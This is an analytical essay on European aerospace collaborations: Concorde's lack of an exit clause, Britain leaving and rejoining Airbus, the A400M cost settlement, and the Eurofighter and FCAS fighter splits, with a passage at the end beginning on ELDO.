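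If both governments had doubts, the treaty gave each a reason to hide them. The first to leave would take the blame and might owe damages, but the two could stop by agreement without legal risk. Burke Trend, the Cabinet secretary, wondered in 1966 whether the French would mind stopping if they could blame Britain. Jenkins believed that a confidential approach in 1964 could have led to "a quiet funeral", and that Britain's public announcement made the French suppress their own worries.

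### Costs rise and the reviews continue

The development cost estimates below cover both countries. They are in the prices of their time, so inflation and devaluation account for part of the increase.

| Date | Estimated development cost |
|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million |
| May 1964 | about twice the first estimate |
| July 1967 | £550–600 million |
| March 1974 | £1,070 million |
| March 1975 | £1,096 million |

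Much of the rest of the increase came from weight. Nick Gardner, who estimated costs for the project, described how a heavier aircraft needed bigger wheels, and the wheels needed a bulge in the wing that added drag. The aircraft then needed more fuel and a heavier structure to carry that fuel. Engineers had to redesign Concorde at least twice.

According to Philip Jones, another official, ministers considered cancellation every three to six months between 1964 and 1974. In 1966 Trend advised Harold Wilson, the prime minister, that leaving could cost nearly as much as staying. In 1968 Tony Benn, the technology minister, tried to create a lawful way out. A state may leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Benn got his French counterpart to agree on terms for judging whether the aircraft had commercial prospects. Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* recounts that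 by the end of 1969 the two governments disagreed about what those terms meant.

Edward Heath's Conservative government had the same argument in 1970 and 1971. Its attorney-general put the possible damages at between £40 million and £230 million. If only future spending counted, the decision depended on what the aircraft would earn. Trend advised that future spending would be a loss even if ministers wrote off everything already spent. The Spectator's *The Concorde* (1971) also argued that only future spending should count, but concluded that production should go ahead.

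Airlines had reserved 74 places in the production queue by 1967, but these were not firm orders, and the head of the British manufacturer called them "phoney". When Pan American gave up its places in January 1973, the market collapsed. Only the British and French state airlines ordered Concorde, five and four aircraft respectively. The manufacturers built 16 production aircraft, and the governments eventually handed the unsold ones to the two airlines, which ended up with seven each.

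By early 1974 a joint committee of officials had agreed that a fundamental change had taken place and that the aircraft was not commercially viable. Labour, back in office under Wilson, announced that Britain's share of the losses on producing 16 aircraft would be £200–225 million, on top of all the development money (Hansard, 1974). In June Wilson asked the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, how his government would answer a request to abandon the project, and Chirac said it would refuse. The French wanted three more aircraft. In July Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to complete the 16 already under way, without committing to more.

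### Was it the missing clause?

The legal risk of withdrawing seems to have been the deciding reason Britain stayed in 1965, and it remained a strong argument in 1968. Philip Jones joked that the first aircraft should have been named after Elwyn Jones, the attorney-general whose advice had kept the project going. But the lack of an exit clause does not by itself explain why Britain stayed for so long. The Conservatives had rejected withdrawal on political grounds in June 1964, and France later abandoned a joint combat aircraft project with Britain "with impunity", as Michell put it.

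Michell gave most weight to Britain's wish to please its European partners, especially France. He found it "almost uncanny" how often a crisis over Concorde coincided with a critical moment in Britain's relations with the EEC. Sakade also finds that Heath stayed in the project partly to protect the negotiations over British entry. This explanation works better for 1970 and 1971 than for 1967, when Trend observed that continuing had done nothing to soften French opposition to British membership. By 1974 Britain was already a member, though ministers still feared the damage from breaking a treaty.

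Jobs mattered more politically than economically. Benn represented Bristol, where many of his constituents worked on Concorde, and he opposed cancellation in 1968. Yet in April 1974 officials found that the aircraft industry had plenty of other work and would be largely unaffected by cancellation.

Sunk costs cannot explain the 1965 decision, because Britain had spent only about £40 million by the middle of 1966. They mattered more by the end of 1974, when the two governments had spent £853 million of the expected £1,096 million (Hansard, 1975) and stopping would have saved much less.

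### Who gained from the lock-in?

France probably gained more than Britain. Its engine industry was well behind, and Touscoz considered the promise of a jointly developed engine a victory for the French negotiators. France also kept a partner that had to pay half, and the work helped build up the aircraft industry in Toulouse. Jenkins thought Britain's reluctance had given it "the worst of both worlds", since it kept paying while much of the work went to a more enthusiastic partner. In Michell's view, Concorde also displaced Britain's part in Airbus, which Britain left in 1969.

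The manufacturers and their workers benefited because the two governments paid for nearly all the development. Passengers also benefited, flying at twice the speed of sound in an aircraft whose purchase price British Airways was allowed to write off. British taxpayers had paid about £880 million by the summer of 1974, at that year's prices (Hansard, 1974).

Sakade concludes that staying in the project cost Britain more than leaving would have, contrary to what ministers believed in the 1960s. He does not compare the two totals, but his conclusion is plausible because the production losses forecast in 1974 were, on their own, close to the highest damages that ministers had feared in 1970. Inflation between those years makes this comparison rough.

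Locking partners in has some merit. Without the treaty, either country could have spent heavily and then seen the other withdraw. In December 1963 a British parliamentary committee warned that a French withdrawal would waste everything Britain had contributed. The treaty kept both countries in, and the engineers produced an aircraft that flew passengers until 2003. But a reluctant partner may also have slowed the work. Benjamin wondered whether Britain's constant reviews had delayed Concorde until most airlines had already chosen the Boeing 747.

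Holding a partner to a project is useful when the project is still worth finishing, but the treaty set no point at which the two governments would review whether it was. Trend concluded in 1966 that future agreements should set a cost ceiling beyond which the partners could reconsider. A ceiling of one and a half times the original estimate would have let Britain and France reconsider Concorde by May 1964, before either had spent very much.

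## How did Airbus survive government exits and cost overruns?

Unlike the Concorde treaty, the 1967 agreement on the first Airbus set a point at which the governments would decide whether the aircraft was worth building. Britain used it to leave in April 1969. France and Germany built the aircraft without Britain, and British industry returned as a full partner ten years later. In 2009 Airbus's military transport, the A400M, was years late and billions of euros over a fixed price, and the governments buying it could have cancelled.

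Airbus survived the British exit because Germany was willing to pay more and the British firm that designed the wings stayed. Airbus engineers had also just replaced the planned aircraft with a smaller one that needed no new engine. The A400M survived because both the governments and the manufacturer expected to lose more by cancelling it than by compromising.

### An agreement with a review date

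Ministers from Britain, France and West Germany signed the agreement in London on 26 September 1967. It covered only the design of the A300, a short-range airliner with 250 to 300 seats, and divided the work as follows.

| Country | Airframe | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 37.5% (Hawker Siddeley) | 75% (Rolls-Royce) |
| France | 37.5% (Sud Aviation) | 12.5% (Snecma) |
| West Germany | 25% (Deutsche Airbus) | 12.5% (MAN) |

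The fullest account is IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025) by Georges Ville, a French engineer who helped negotiate the later Franco-German agreement and then ran Airbus's finances. The three governments were to decide by 30 June 1968 whether to continue. To go ahead, they had to be satisfied that the A300 would cost 30 per cent less to operate than a Boeing 727, that airlines would order enough of them, and that development would cost less than 1.8 billion francs. The last condition resembled the cost ceiling that Burke Trend had recommended after Concorde.

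The A300 did badly on these tests. Airlines disliked the cramped cabin that officials had specified. A more comfortable cabin made the aircraft heavier and more expensive per seat, so the designers added seats to spread the cost. By November 1968 the planned take-off weight had risen from 120 to 150 tonnes, and only the RB207, an engine that Rolls-Royce would have to develop specially, was powerful enough. Rolls-Royce was also developing a smaller engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's TriStar. Roger Béteille, the French engineer who directed the A300, found that its two engines would cost $1.54 million, almost as much as the $1.64 million for the TriStar's three.

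The French government was losing confidence too. In the spring of 1968 it privately favoured stopping the project, and that summer it gave Henri Ziegler, the new head of Sud Aviation, six months to rescue it.

### Why Britain stopped paying

In December 1968 the manufacturers withdrew the design and said they would propose a version with about 250 seats. Tony Benn, Britain's technology minister, told Parliament that he could not commit the government to paying for it (Hansard's *European Airbus*). On 10 April 1969 he told the French and German ministers that Britain was not satisfied, and they decided to go ahead by themselves.

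Benn gave MPs his reasons six days later (Hansard, 1969). He doubted that the aircraft would sell well enough to recover its development costs, and his partners would not commit to a European engine. He had thought all three governments agreed that airlines should place orders before the launch and that the engine should be European, but France and Germany had changed their positions on both. One MP warned that Britain would lose the value of Hawker Siddeley's work and Rolls-Royce's place on the aircraft. Benn replied that the greatest political disaster would be to "abandon economic criteria in the investment of public money in advanced technology". He also denied that Britain had pulled out, although a year later the government saw no reason to reconsider.

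Britain had other options by then. Rolls-Royce no longer depended on Airbus because it had the Lockheed contract, and the British Aircraft Corporation was proposing an airliner of similar size, the BAC 3-11. Britain asked its partners to assess the two aircraft together, but Hansard records that the French and German governments declined. Ville thinks that Britain lost interest once Rolls-Royce had its American customer, and that officials used the 3-11 to try to draw Germany away from France. He is not a neutral witness, since he was so angry that he gave up whisky for thirty years, until Britain's national airline ordered an Airbus.

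*Perfidious Albion?* is more sympathetic to Britain, stressing its weak public finances and the upheaval in its industry, though it also treats the trouble over the Rolls-Royce engine as decisive. Benn's worry about sales was reasonable, since Airbus had lost a total of $650 million by the end of 1978. His insistence on a European engine was less clearly about value for money, because in practice it meant a Rolls-Royce engine. The government abandoned the 3-11 in December 1970, which left Britain without a large airliner of its own or a share in the management of Airbus.

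### A smaller aircraft and a new paymaster

Béteille had started work on a smaller A300 in the spring of 1968. He kept it quiet because he feared that the project's many opponents would use any change of plan as an excuse to stop it. Reducing the dimensions by about a tenth cut the capacity to 250 seats. The aircraft could then use an engine already in development for an American airliner, and Airbus chose one from General Electric in October 1969. The governments had set aside twice as much for the engine as for the airframe in the design phase, so avoiding a new engine saved a lot of money. It also prevented Rolls-Royce and the British government from holding up the project any longer.

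Germany replaced Britain as a payer. On 29 May 1969, seven weeks after Benn's refusal, France and Germany agreed to share the project equally and to lend their manufacturers a total of 2.05 billion francs for development. Germany had disliked being the junior partner, and the British exit gave it equal status.

The wings were a harder problem because Britain's Hawker Siddeley had the expertise, and managers found no satisfactory replacement in France, Germany or the Netherlands. The French firm Dassault could have done the work, but it was busy with its own airliner and would have delayed the A300 by more than a year. Hawker Siddeley therefore stayed as a subcontractor. It put 151.7 million francs of its own money into developing the wing and, according to IRSEM, the German government contributed 205 million, more than half the total.

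If Hawker Siddeley had left with its government, the project would have lost at least a year while American competitors were taking orders. Benn did not try to pull the firm out and told MPs that its position was "not necessarily affected". Britain also left before the partners had built an aircraft or begun most of the spending, which limited the damage.

### The price of coming back

Britain had a way to rejoin Airbus in the late 1970s, when the consortium planned a smaller airliner, the A310, that needed a new wing. Hawker Siddeley had by then become part of the state-owned British Aerospace. From 1977, Béteille had a Franco-German team in Bremen design an alternative to a British wing, because he believed the way to keep the British was to show them that Airbus could manage without them.

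British Aerospace had an alternative too. *Riding Two Horses* (Sakade, 2015) describes how Boeing tried to draw British firms into its 757 airliner programme. James Callaghan, the prime minister, leaned towards Boeing, but British Aerospace refused the offer. Les Huckfield, a junior industry minister, told Parliament that the work would have used only a limited range of the company's skills and not preserved its ability to design aircraft (Hansard, 1979).

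France wanted British Airways to order Airbuses as part of the deal. The airline ordered 38 Boeings instead, and the French transport minister threatened to break off the talks and give the wing work to Germany. An order for ten A300s from Laker Airways, a private British airline, saved the deal.

British Aerospace joined on 1 January 1979 with a 20 per cent share. The French and German partners' shares each fell to 37.9 per cent, and the Spanish firm CASA, which had joined in the early 1970s, held 4.2 per cent. The partners raised the majority needed for major decisions from 75 per cent to more than 80 per cent (Hansard, 1978). The other three held exactly 80 per cent between them, so they could not outvote British Aerospace, although the old rule still applied for a time to some decisions about the A300. Each partner promised to stay out of competing projects unless the others agreed. British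 Aerospace expected to invest £250 million by 1983, and the government offered it up to £50 million.

Britain paid an entry fee of $50 million, a fifth of Airbus's net assets. The partners did not charge it for a fifth of the $650 million in past losses, which would have added $130 million. Unlike a new member of the European Southern Observatory, Britain paid little for joining after others had taken the early risk.

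But during Britain's ten years outside Airbus, Hawker Siddeley had no say in running the programme, and Hansard records that French and German equipment makers were preferred over British ones. Rejoining was also still risky. According to a leaked memorandum, the Treasury thought the A310 could lose Britain £110 million.

### Loans that sales repay

Governments paid for most Airbus development through launch loans. A government lends its national manufacturer money to design an aircraft, and the manufacturer repays it in instalments as customers take delivery. If the aircraft sells badly, the government loses some or all of its money.

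The four main governments signed an agreement on the A310 in 1981. *Overeenkomst betreffende het Airbus-programma* (1982), published in the Dutch treaty publication Tractatenblad, gives the repayment schedule.

| Aircraft delivered | Repayment per aircraft, as a share of the loan | Total repaid by the end of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 51–100 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 101–200 | 0.35% | 50% |
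| 201–300 | 0.5% | 100% |

The manufacturers received a royalty from the 301st aircraft onward. The repayment schedule gave a lender a reason to keep the aircraft in production, since stopping after 100 deliveries would have left 85 per cent of its loan unpaid. Britain had no comparable reason to continue with Concorde, because the project's backers never expected sales to recover the development money.

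The A310 agreement also made it hard for a government to escape its share. Britain, France and Germany could each veto any decision by the committee that supervised the programme, including a decision to end it. If a manufacturer failed to pay for its part of the development, its government owed the others the money. The governments also agreed not to support their Airbus manufacturers in rival projects without the committee's consent. The Franco-German agreement of 1969 had no procedure for withdrawal, and Ville counts that among the reasons Airbus succeeded.

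A government could still decline to fund the next aircraft. Britain lent £249.3 million for the A320 and up to £450 million for the A330 and A340 (Hansard, 1990). FlightGlobal reported that the Treasury was sceptical about funding new versions of the A340 before the government agreed to lend £123 million, about a third of British Aerospace's development costs. If ministers had refused, British Aerospace would have had to find the money elsewhere or give up some of the work, but it would have remained a partner in Airbus. Launch loans therefore worked rather like ESA's optional programmes.

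### From partnership to company

The partners founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French form of business partnership. It needed no capital of its own, but each member was liable for all its debts. Airbus Industrie managed the programme and sold the aircraft, while the members kept their own factories and supplied parts at agreed prices.

Ville thinks Airbus survived the mid-1970s, when sales were poor and many people wanted to shut it down, partly because closing such a partnership was so complicated. A single member's departure would also have been very disruptive, because each member made different parts of the aircraft in its own factories. If British Aerospace had left, it could have taken the wing factories with it.

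The members concealed their costs from one another, which made it hard to know whether the whole business made money. Reviews in 1988 and 1992 recommended a single company, but the members did not agree to form one until the end of the 1990s. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into EADS, which owned 80 per cent of the new Airbus company. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, owned the other 20 per cent.

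After that, an owner could leave by selling its shares, and the factories would stay with Airbus. When the British government left in 1969, a British manufacturer had stayed in the project. BAE Systems, also a manufacturer, sold its whole stake to EADS in 2006, and workers in Britain continued to build the wings.

Governments still had influence through their loans, their shares in EADS and their orders for military aircraft. Those orders mattered most for the A400M.

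### The A400M: too expensive to cancel

In 2003 Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Turkey ordered 180 A400M transport aircraft for a fixed price of €20 billion. OCCAR, a European arms procurement organisation, managed the contract. Italy and Portugal had already dropped out, and Germany had reduced its planned order from 73 aircraft to 60. South Africa later ordered eight but cancelled them in 2009 as costs rose.

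By 2009 the A400M was three to four years late, which gave the seven governments a contractual right to cancel. They instead agreed to a standstill and extended it while they negotiated. Al Defaiya's *EADS Strikes A400M Finance Deal* (2010) put the overrun at about €5.2 billion and reported that EADS had threatened to end the project unless its customers paid more. AIN's *A400M understanding reached, EADS declares loss* (2010) put the possible overrun at 40 per cent, or €8 billion.

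The two sides settled in March 2010. EADS (2010) announced the main terms, and Bruxelles2's *The A400M comes out of the tunnel* (2010) also reported the value of the penalties and the limit on order cuts.

| What the governments conceded | Value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | €2 billion | Payable in cash or by taking fewer aircraft, up to 10 in total |
| Penalties for late delivery | €1.2 billion | Waived |
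| Export financing | €1.5 billion | Repayable from future export sales |

These concessions were nominally worth €4.7 billion, but only the price rise was extra money that the governments did not expect to get back. Spread over 180 aircraft, it raised the price of each from about €111 million to €122 million. Germany eventually cut its order by seven aircraft and Britain by three, reducing the total to 170. Workshare was also part of the bargaining. DW's *Airplane rescue* reported that Spain made a late attempt to move Airbus jobs out of Britain during a dispute over British support.

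If the customers had cancelled, EADS would have had to refund more than €5 billion in advance payments, much of which it had already spent. On the lower estimate of the overrun, EADS had about €3.2 billion left to cover after the €2 billion price rise, so finishing the aircraft was clearly cheaper. On the higher estimate, it had about €6 billion to cover and finishing might have cost as much as cancelling, which made its threat to stop more believable.

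If the governments had cancelled, they would have recovered their advances but gone without aircraft they had hoped to use in Afghanistan from 2009. They would have had to buy American transports or start again, so cancellation made financial sense only if they could find a suitable replacement for less than the new price of about €22 billion. The refund would also have come from a company that employed many of their citizens. Airbus argued that its factories were too politically important to fail, and the governments' willingness to pay suggests they agreed.

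The fixed price was supposed to make the manufacturer bear any overrun, but that would work only if the governments were willing to let the project fail. France's defence minister concluded that governments should demand regular, detailed reports even from firms working at a fixed price. Ville had drawn almost the opposite lesson from the A300. He thought fixed sums without government checks on costs had made the partners efficient. The difference may be that the A300 had to win orders from airlines, which could buy from Boeing instead.

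Airbus and its customers signed the amended contract in April 2011 but began renegotiating in March 2017. Airbus (2018) warned that further losses could be large. They signed another amendment in 2019, sixteen years after agreeing on a fixed price.

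## Why do European fighter partnerships split?

European fighter partnerships have split mainly because France and its partners needed different aircraft and could not agree on who would lead the design. In August 1985 Britain, West Germany and Italy went ahead with what became the Eurofighter, and France built the Rafale alone. On 8 June 2026 France and Germany gave up the joint fighter at the centre of their Future Combat Air System (FCAS), nine years after launching it.

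Dassault Aviation, the French fighter manufacturer, was at the centre of both disputes. It can design a complete combat aircraft, so it has less to gain from sharing control than a firm that needs partners. Germany threatened to leave Eurofighter in 1992, but its partners kept it in the programme by accepting a delay and cheaper equipment.

### Five air forces and two aircraft

In December 1983 the air staffs of France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain agreed on an outline for a shared fighter, but not on its weight. France wanted an empty weight of about nine tonnes, while Britain wanted nearer eleven. The French navy needed to fly the aircraft from carriers, where extra weight makes launching and landing harder, and a lighter aircraft would also be cheaper to export. Britain and West Germany mainly wanted a fighter to defend against Soviet aircraft, and Britain in particular wanted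 long range.

France also asked for Dassault to lead the design and for nearly half of the work, usually put at 46 per cent. An equal split among the five partners would have given it 20 per cent. Under these terms, the other four would have paid more than half the bill for an aircraft designed by a French firm around French requirements.

France and its potential partners did not depend on each other to build a fighter. Britain, West Germany and Italy had already built the Tornado together, after France dropped a joint combat aircraft with Britain in 1967. Dassault and British Aerospace were also each building an experimental fighter, and both flew in the summer of 1986. On 2 August 1985, in Turin, the three Tornado partners decided to proceed without France. Spain joined them in September despite French pressure to stay out.

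Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) attributes the split to Dassault's preference for working alone. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the French navy's need for a carrier aircraft didn't come from Dassault.

### Work in proportion to promised orders

The four Eurofighter governments divided the work according to how many aircraft each planned to buy. They revised the shares when they signed the production contract in 1998.

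| Country | First plan | Share of work | 1998 contract | Share of work | Bought under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 | 33% | 232 | 37% | 160 |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 180 | 29% | 143 |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 20% | 96 |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 14% | 73 |
| Total | 765 | 100% | 620 | 100% | 472 |

A government could overstate its order at little immediate cost, because its firms received design work and built factories years before it had to buy the last aircraft. By the mid-1990s Germany planned to buy only 140 Eurofighters. The four partner countries then planned to buy 580 in total, so Germany's share of the work should have fallen to 24 per cent. In January 1996 it settled the dispute over its share by adding 40 aircraft to its plan, which justified 29 per cent. It eventually bought 143 under the contract, three more than it had planned before the increase.

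If Germany had declared an order of 143 Eurofighters in 1998 and its partners had kept their figures, its share of the work would have been about 25 per cent. But the partners overstated their orders too, and Germany ended up buying about 30 per cent of the aircraft. A government that declared its order honestly would therefore have lost work to the others. The exaggeration also made each aircraft more expensive, because the partners spread the fixed costs of a programme planned for 620 aircraft over about a quarter fewer.

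### Germany threatens to leave

Volker Rühe, Germany's new defence minister, announced in the summer of 1992 that Germany would not buy the fighter as planned. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and reunification was taking up much of the German budget. Germany had agreed to help develop the aircraft but not yet to produce it, so it could refuse to buy any without breaking an agreement. It would still have owed its contracted share of the development work, roughly a third.

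Rühe wanted a smaller, cheaper aircraft. The manufacturers studied several alternatives and found that most would cost more, because the partners would have to pay for new development on top of what they had already spent. In December 1992 the four governments agreed to continue with the existing aircraft under a new name, Eurofighter 2000, but to delay its entry into service and let each country choose cheaper equipment. Rühe's threat to withdraw won these concessions, but the money already spent on development made it hard for him to carry out the threat.

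The production agreements made it more expensive to back out. A government that cut its order could owe compensation to its partners and the manufacturers. Britain wanted this protection in case Germany changed its mind again, but the terms applied to Britain too. By 2009, Britain no longer wanted the full 232 aircraft, but it ordered another 40 that year. The compensation it would probably have owed was widely reported as one reason.

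### What France and Germany agreed in 2017

President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017 to replace the Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters. Spain joined later. The plan combined a new fighter and its engine with drones and a "combat cloud", a secure network linking them. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) put the cost of the whole project at €100 billion.

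*FCAS*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, describes the fighter programme as primarily political. France and Germany paired it with a joint battle tank so that both countries' industries would benefit. German politicians accepted compromises on the fighter partly to keep the tank project moving, because that project seemed necessary for Germany's tank industry to survive.

Dassault led the work on the fighter but had only about a third of it, because the work was divided roughly equally among France, Germany and Spain. Airbus, its main rival, represented both Germany and Spain and so had the other two-thirds. Dassault wanted the authority to choose suppliers and settle design questions, but Airbus did not want to become a subcontractor on an aircraft that Germany and Spain were largely paying for.

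The first phase began in 2020. In 2022, top political leaders had to intervene to settle the division of work and access to each company's existing technology before the next phase could start. RUSI reports that the heads of both companies kept complaining publicly about their partners. The project was due to enter more advanced development in 2025, but neither company submitted the required bid.

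### The last attempts to save the fighter

Ministers and officials failed to break the deadlock in the summer and autumn of 2025. Press reports in July said France wanted about 80 per cent of the work on the fighter, far more than it had sought in 1985. The governments promised a joint statement by Christmas but did not produce one, and the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 brought no agreement. In March the governments appointed a French and a German mediator. AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) reports that the mediators found no solution and that Dassault's head continued to reject a "co-managed" aircraft. Another attempt in mid-April failed.

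Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz discussed the project at a summit in Montenegro in early June and concluded that the companies would not agree. Officials in Berlin and Paris announced the end of the joint fighter on 8 June. The combat cloud would continue under the FCAS name. Rinke reports that the name was kept to spare Macron from declaring the whole project over.

It is unclear whether one country left the other. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Germany had told France it wanted to withdraw from the fighter, but officials in both capitals described a shared decision and blamed the companies. Their account helped both governments because neither had to take responsibility for abandoning the other, a way out that Britain and France never found with Concorde.

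The countries' different military needs were an obstacle, as were the companies. France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier. Merz said Germany needed neither capability, and he had questioned whether it needed a new piloted fighter at all.

RUSI also points to political changes since 2017. Macron was weak at home and had little influence over Dassault. Merz had a much larger defence budget, and his Bavarian allies wanted to protect the aircraft factories in their state. German tank manufacturers were growing quickly and no longer needed the joint tank, so Germany had less reason to give way on the fighter.

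Different requirements can break a partnership even when it saves money overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that Germany could get a suitable fighter elsewhere for 45, France could build its more demanding one for 60, and a shared aircraft that met both sets of needs would cost 80. If they split the cost equally, each pays 40 and both save. If quarrels and delays raise the joint bill to 95, each pays 47.5 and Germany does better by leaving, even though two separate aircraft would cost 105.

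France could keep Germany in by paying at least 50 of the 95. But France had less money to spare, and paying more would have given it an even stronger claim to lead.

### Germany looks for another partner

The day after the announcement, Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said the country would not set up a programme in this way again (Sprenger, 2026, *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*). Eight companies led by Airbus had already sent the German government a paper on what they could contribute to a new fighter. They called themselves Team Gen 6 and included the engine manufacturer MTU and the electronics firm Hensoldt. Industry sources said this was not an attempt to launch a new aircraft, according to *Airbus-led alliance lobbies Germany on fighter jet project* (Hepher and Heine, 2026).

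Pistorius later ruled out a purely German fighter, saying it would be too much for the country's industry. RUSI had reached a similar conclusion in April, noting that Germany had not developed a fighter and engine outside a multinational project since 1945, while France had the skills but was short of money.

One alternative is to join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which Britain, Italy and Japan formed in December 2022 by combining their plans for a new fighter. They signed a treaty a year later. BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of Edgewing, the joint company designing the aircraft, which is supposed to enter service in 2035.

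British prime minister Andy Burnham raised German participation in GCAP with Merz on 8 October. According to Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026), Berlin agreed to explore the idea but called this "neither a decision nor a pre-decision".

All three GCAP members would have to agree to let Germany in, according to *德国六代机合作艰难求破局* (郭, 2026), an article in a Chinese military newspaper. If Germany became an equal member, each existing partner's share would fall from a third to a quarter. Each would pay less but also lose a quarter of its work, and the companies have already divided the main tasks. *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing* (Kington, 2026) reported in June that Leonardo's chief executive welcomed the extra money and expertise but warned about the timing. Japan is especially worried about delay because it plans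 to replace its F-2 fighters in 2035.

In November the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister wanted to offer Germany only observer status. Observers, such as Canada, have no part in the design. Italy denied the report and said it saw observer status as a first step to full membership. Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, doubted the denial, noting that Italy and Japan had both reacted coolly to Burnham's offer. Germany is unlikely to accept a role that brings its industry no work.

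Germany could also develop an aircraft with Spain and Sweden, whose manufacturer Saab builds the Gripen fighter. Officials in Pistorius's ministry reportedly preferred this to GCAP. In *Schweden oder Briten*, Linnemann (2026) describes their leaked paper, in which they argued that the three countries had similar military needs and suggested that Airbus and Saab form a joint company. He also raises the possibility that someone leaked the paper to improve Germany's position in the GCAP talks.

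RUSI is less sure that Sweden's and Germany's needs match. Sweden has traditionally preferred compact aircraft that can operate from scattered airstrips, while Germany relies on large bases. Neither country has an obvious source for a new engine. Sweden has made no commitment, and the aircraft would not be ready before the early 2040s.

Germany had not decided on its next-generation fighter by early December 2026, but Pistorius has promised a decision by the end of March 2027. Prior (2026), in *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision*, values the choice at €80 billion or more and reports that the ministry may buy more American F-35s to fill the gap. The F-35 makes finding a partner less urgent for Germany, but buying more of them would give German firms no experience of designing a fighter and would deepen the country's dependence on the United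 States.

### The quarrel spreads to Eurodrone

Airbus and Dassault were also partners in Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone for Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Airbus leads the project, and Dassault was one of its main subcontractors. Reports of a dispute appeared within days of the fighter project's end. *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in July Dassault's chief executive, Eric Trappier, accused Airbus of trying to exclude his company.

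By November Dassault was out of the project and was seeking compensation from Airbus through arbitration. La Lettre's *Eurodrone* (2026) reports that the French armed forces remain in the programme and will pay less because of the break. Some of the cost appears to have moved to Germany. The Bundestag's budget committee approved an extra €291.3 million for 2027 and €507.6 million in commitments for later years, a total of €798.9 million. The official reasons were design improvements and a change in how the partners share costs. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Eurodrone*, thinks the cost-sharing change probably reflects France's smaller part, but the figures do not show how much of the increase it explains.

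ntv's *Airbus und Dassault sollen auch bei Drohnenprojekt streiten* (2026) suggested that French budget cuts were behind the trouble. If so, the Eurodrone dispute is not simply a continuation of the argument over who leads. It does show that a manufacturer can leave a project while its government stays, the reverse of what happened at Airbus in 1969.

### The two breaks compared

| | 1985 | 2026 |
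|---|---|---|
| Partners | France, Britain, West Germany, Italy, Spain | France, Germany, Spain |
| Leadership | France wanted Dassault to lead, and the others refused | Dassault led the fighter but rejected joint management with Airbus |
| French requirements | Light and able to use a carrier | Able to carry nuclear weapons and use a carrier |
| German requirements | A heavier fighter for air defence | Conventional weapons, no carrier use |
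| Workshare | France wanted about 46% | France reportedly wanted about 80% |
| Time since the start | Less than two years | Nine years |
| France's alternative | Its own fighter | Its own fighter, but with tight finances |
| Germany's alternative | A fighter with the Tornado partners | GCAP, a project with Sweden, or more F-35s |
| Work still shared | None on the fighter | The combat cloud |

The French position changed little in forty years. The Rafale's success probably hardened it, since Dassault had shown it could build a fighter alone and, from 2015, export it widely. Germany's alternative to working with France was much weaker in 2026 than in 1985, when it could continue with partners it already worked with. In 2026 it had plenty of money but no agreed partner with the skills to lead a design.

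France and Germany appeared to need each other more in 2026 than in 1985, yet they still split. One reason may be that the two governments could agree to pay for an aircraft but could not make the companies work together.

### Would everyone be better off apart?

France's experience with the Rafale is the best evidence for splitting. France got an aircraft that could fly from its carrier and carry its nuclear weapons, and that it could export without a partner's permission. Britain had less freedom with the Eurofighter, because Germany blocked further sales to Saudi Arabia for years. Splitting can also save time. Cédric Perrin, who chairs the French Senate's defence committee, told AFP that the sooner the leaders decided, the less time they would lose in moving on.

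The objection to separate fighter projects is that Europe pays for the same work several times. Chatham House counts four new projects, including Swedish and Turkish ones, and says there may soon be a fifth. It compares this with the 1980s and 1990s, when Europe developed the Eurofighter, the Rafale and the Gripen, which then competed for the same export customers. Qatar, for example, bought both the Rafale and the Eurofighter. Chatham House would prefer a single European fighter, or at least one shared by Britain, France and Germany.

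Keeping the combat cloud in common would preserve some of the benefits expected from a shared fighter, but probably not many. RUSI doubts that France and Germany can develop an engine together once they have separate aircraft, and it expects joint work on drones and electronics to suffer too.

Building separate fighters duplicates costs, but a single fighter would not remove the disagreements that caused both splits. France would still need a carrier aircraft, and Dassault would still want to lead. Chatham House concedes that governments have few ways to influence a company that prefers to work alone.

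The case for splitting was much stronger in 1985 than in 2026. In 1985 the partners had spent less than two years on joint studies, and Dassault and British Aerospace were building experimental aircraft that later helped them develop the Rafale and the Eurofighter. By 2026 the FCAS partners had spent nine years and billions of euros, and Germany still had no agreed design for a successor to the Eurofighter.

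## Why did Europe's first joint rocket programme collapse, and what did its successor change?

France and Germany's joint fighter project failed partly because two companies could not agree on who would lead it. The governments that signed up to the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) in 1962 had avoided that argument by putting nobody in charge. Each country built its own part of a rocket called Europa, and none of Europa's eleven launches put a satellite into orbit.

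Britain, which paid the most, refused in 1968 to cover any further overruns and then left. Its exit damaged the programme, but the Europa rocket was already failing and kept failing when France and Germany provided most of the money. Its successor, ESA, was founded in 1975 and has never lost a member. ESA lets members choose most of the projects they pay for and leave a project if its cost grows by more than a fifth.

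### One rocket, built in pieces

In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak ballistic missile and began looking for partners to help turn it into a satellite launcher. Harold Macmillan's government wanted to share the cost and, as with Concorde, to improve Britain's chances of joining the EEC. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, describe ELDO as "a child of political, not technical parentage".

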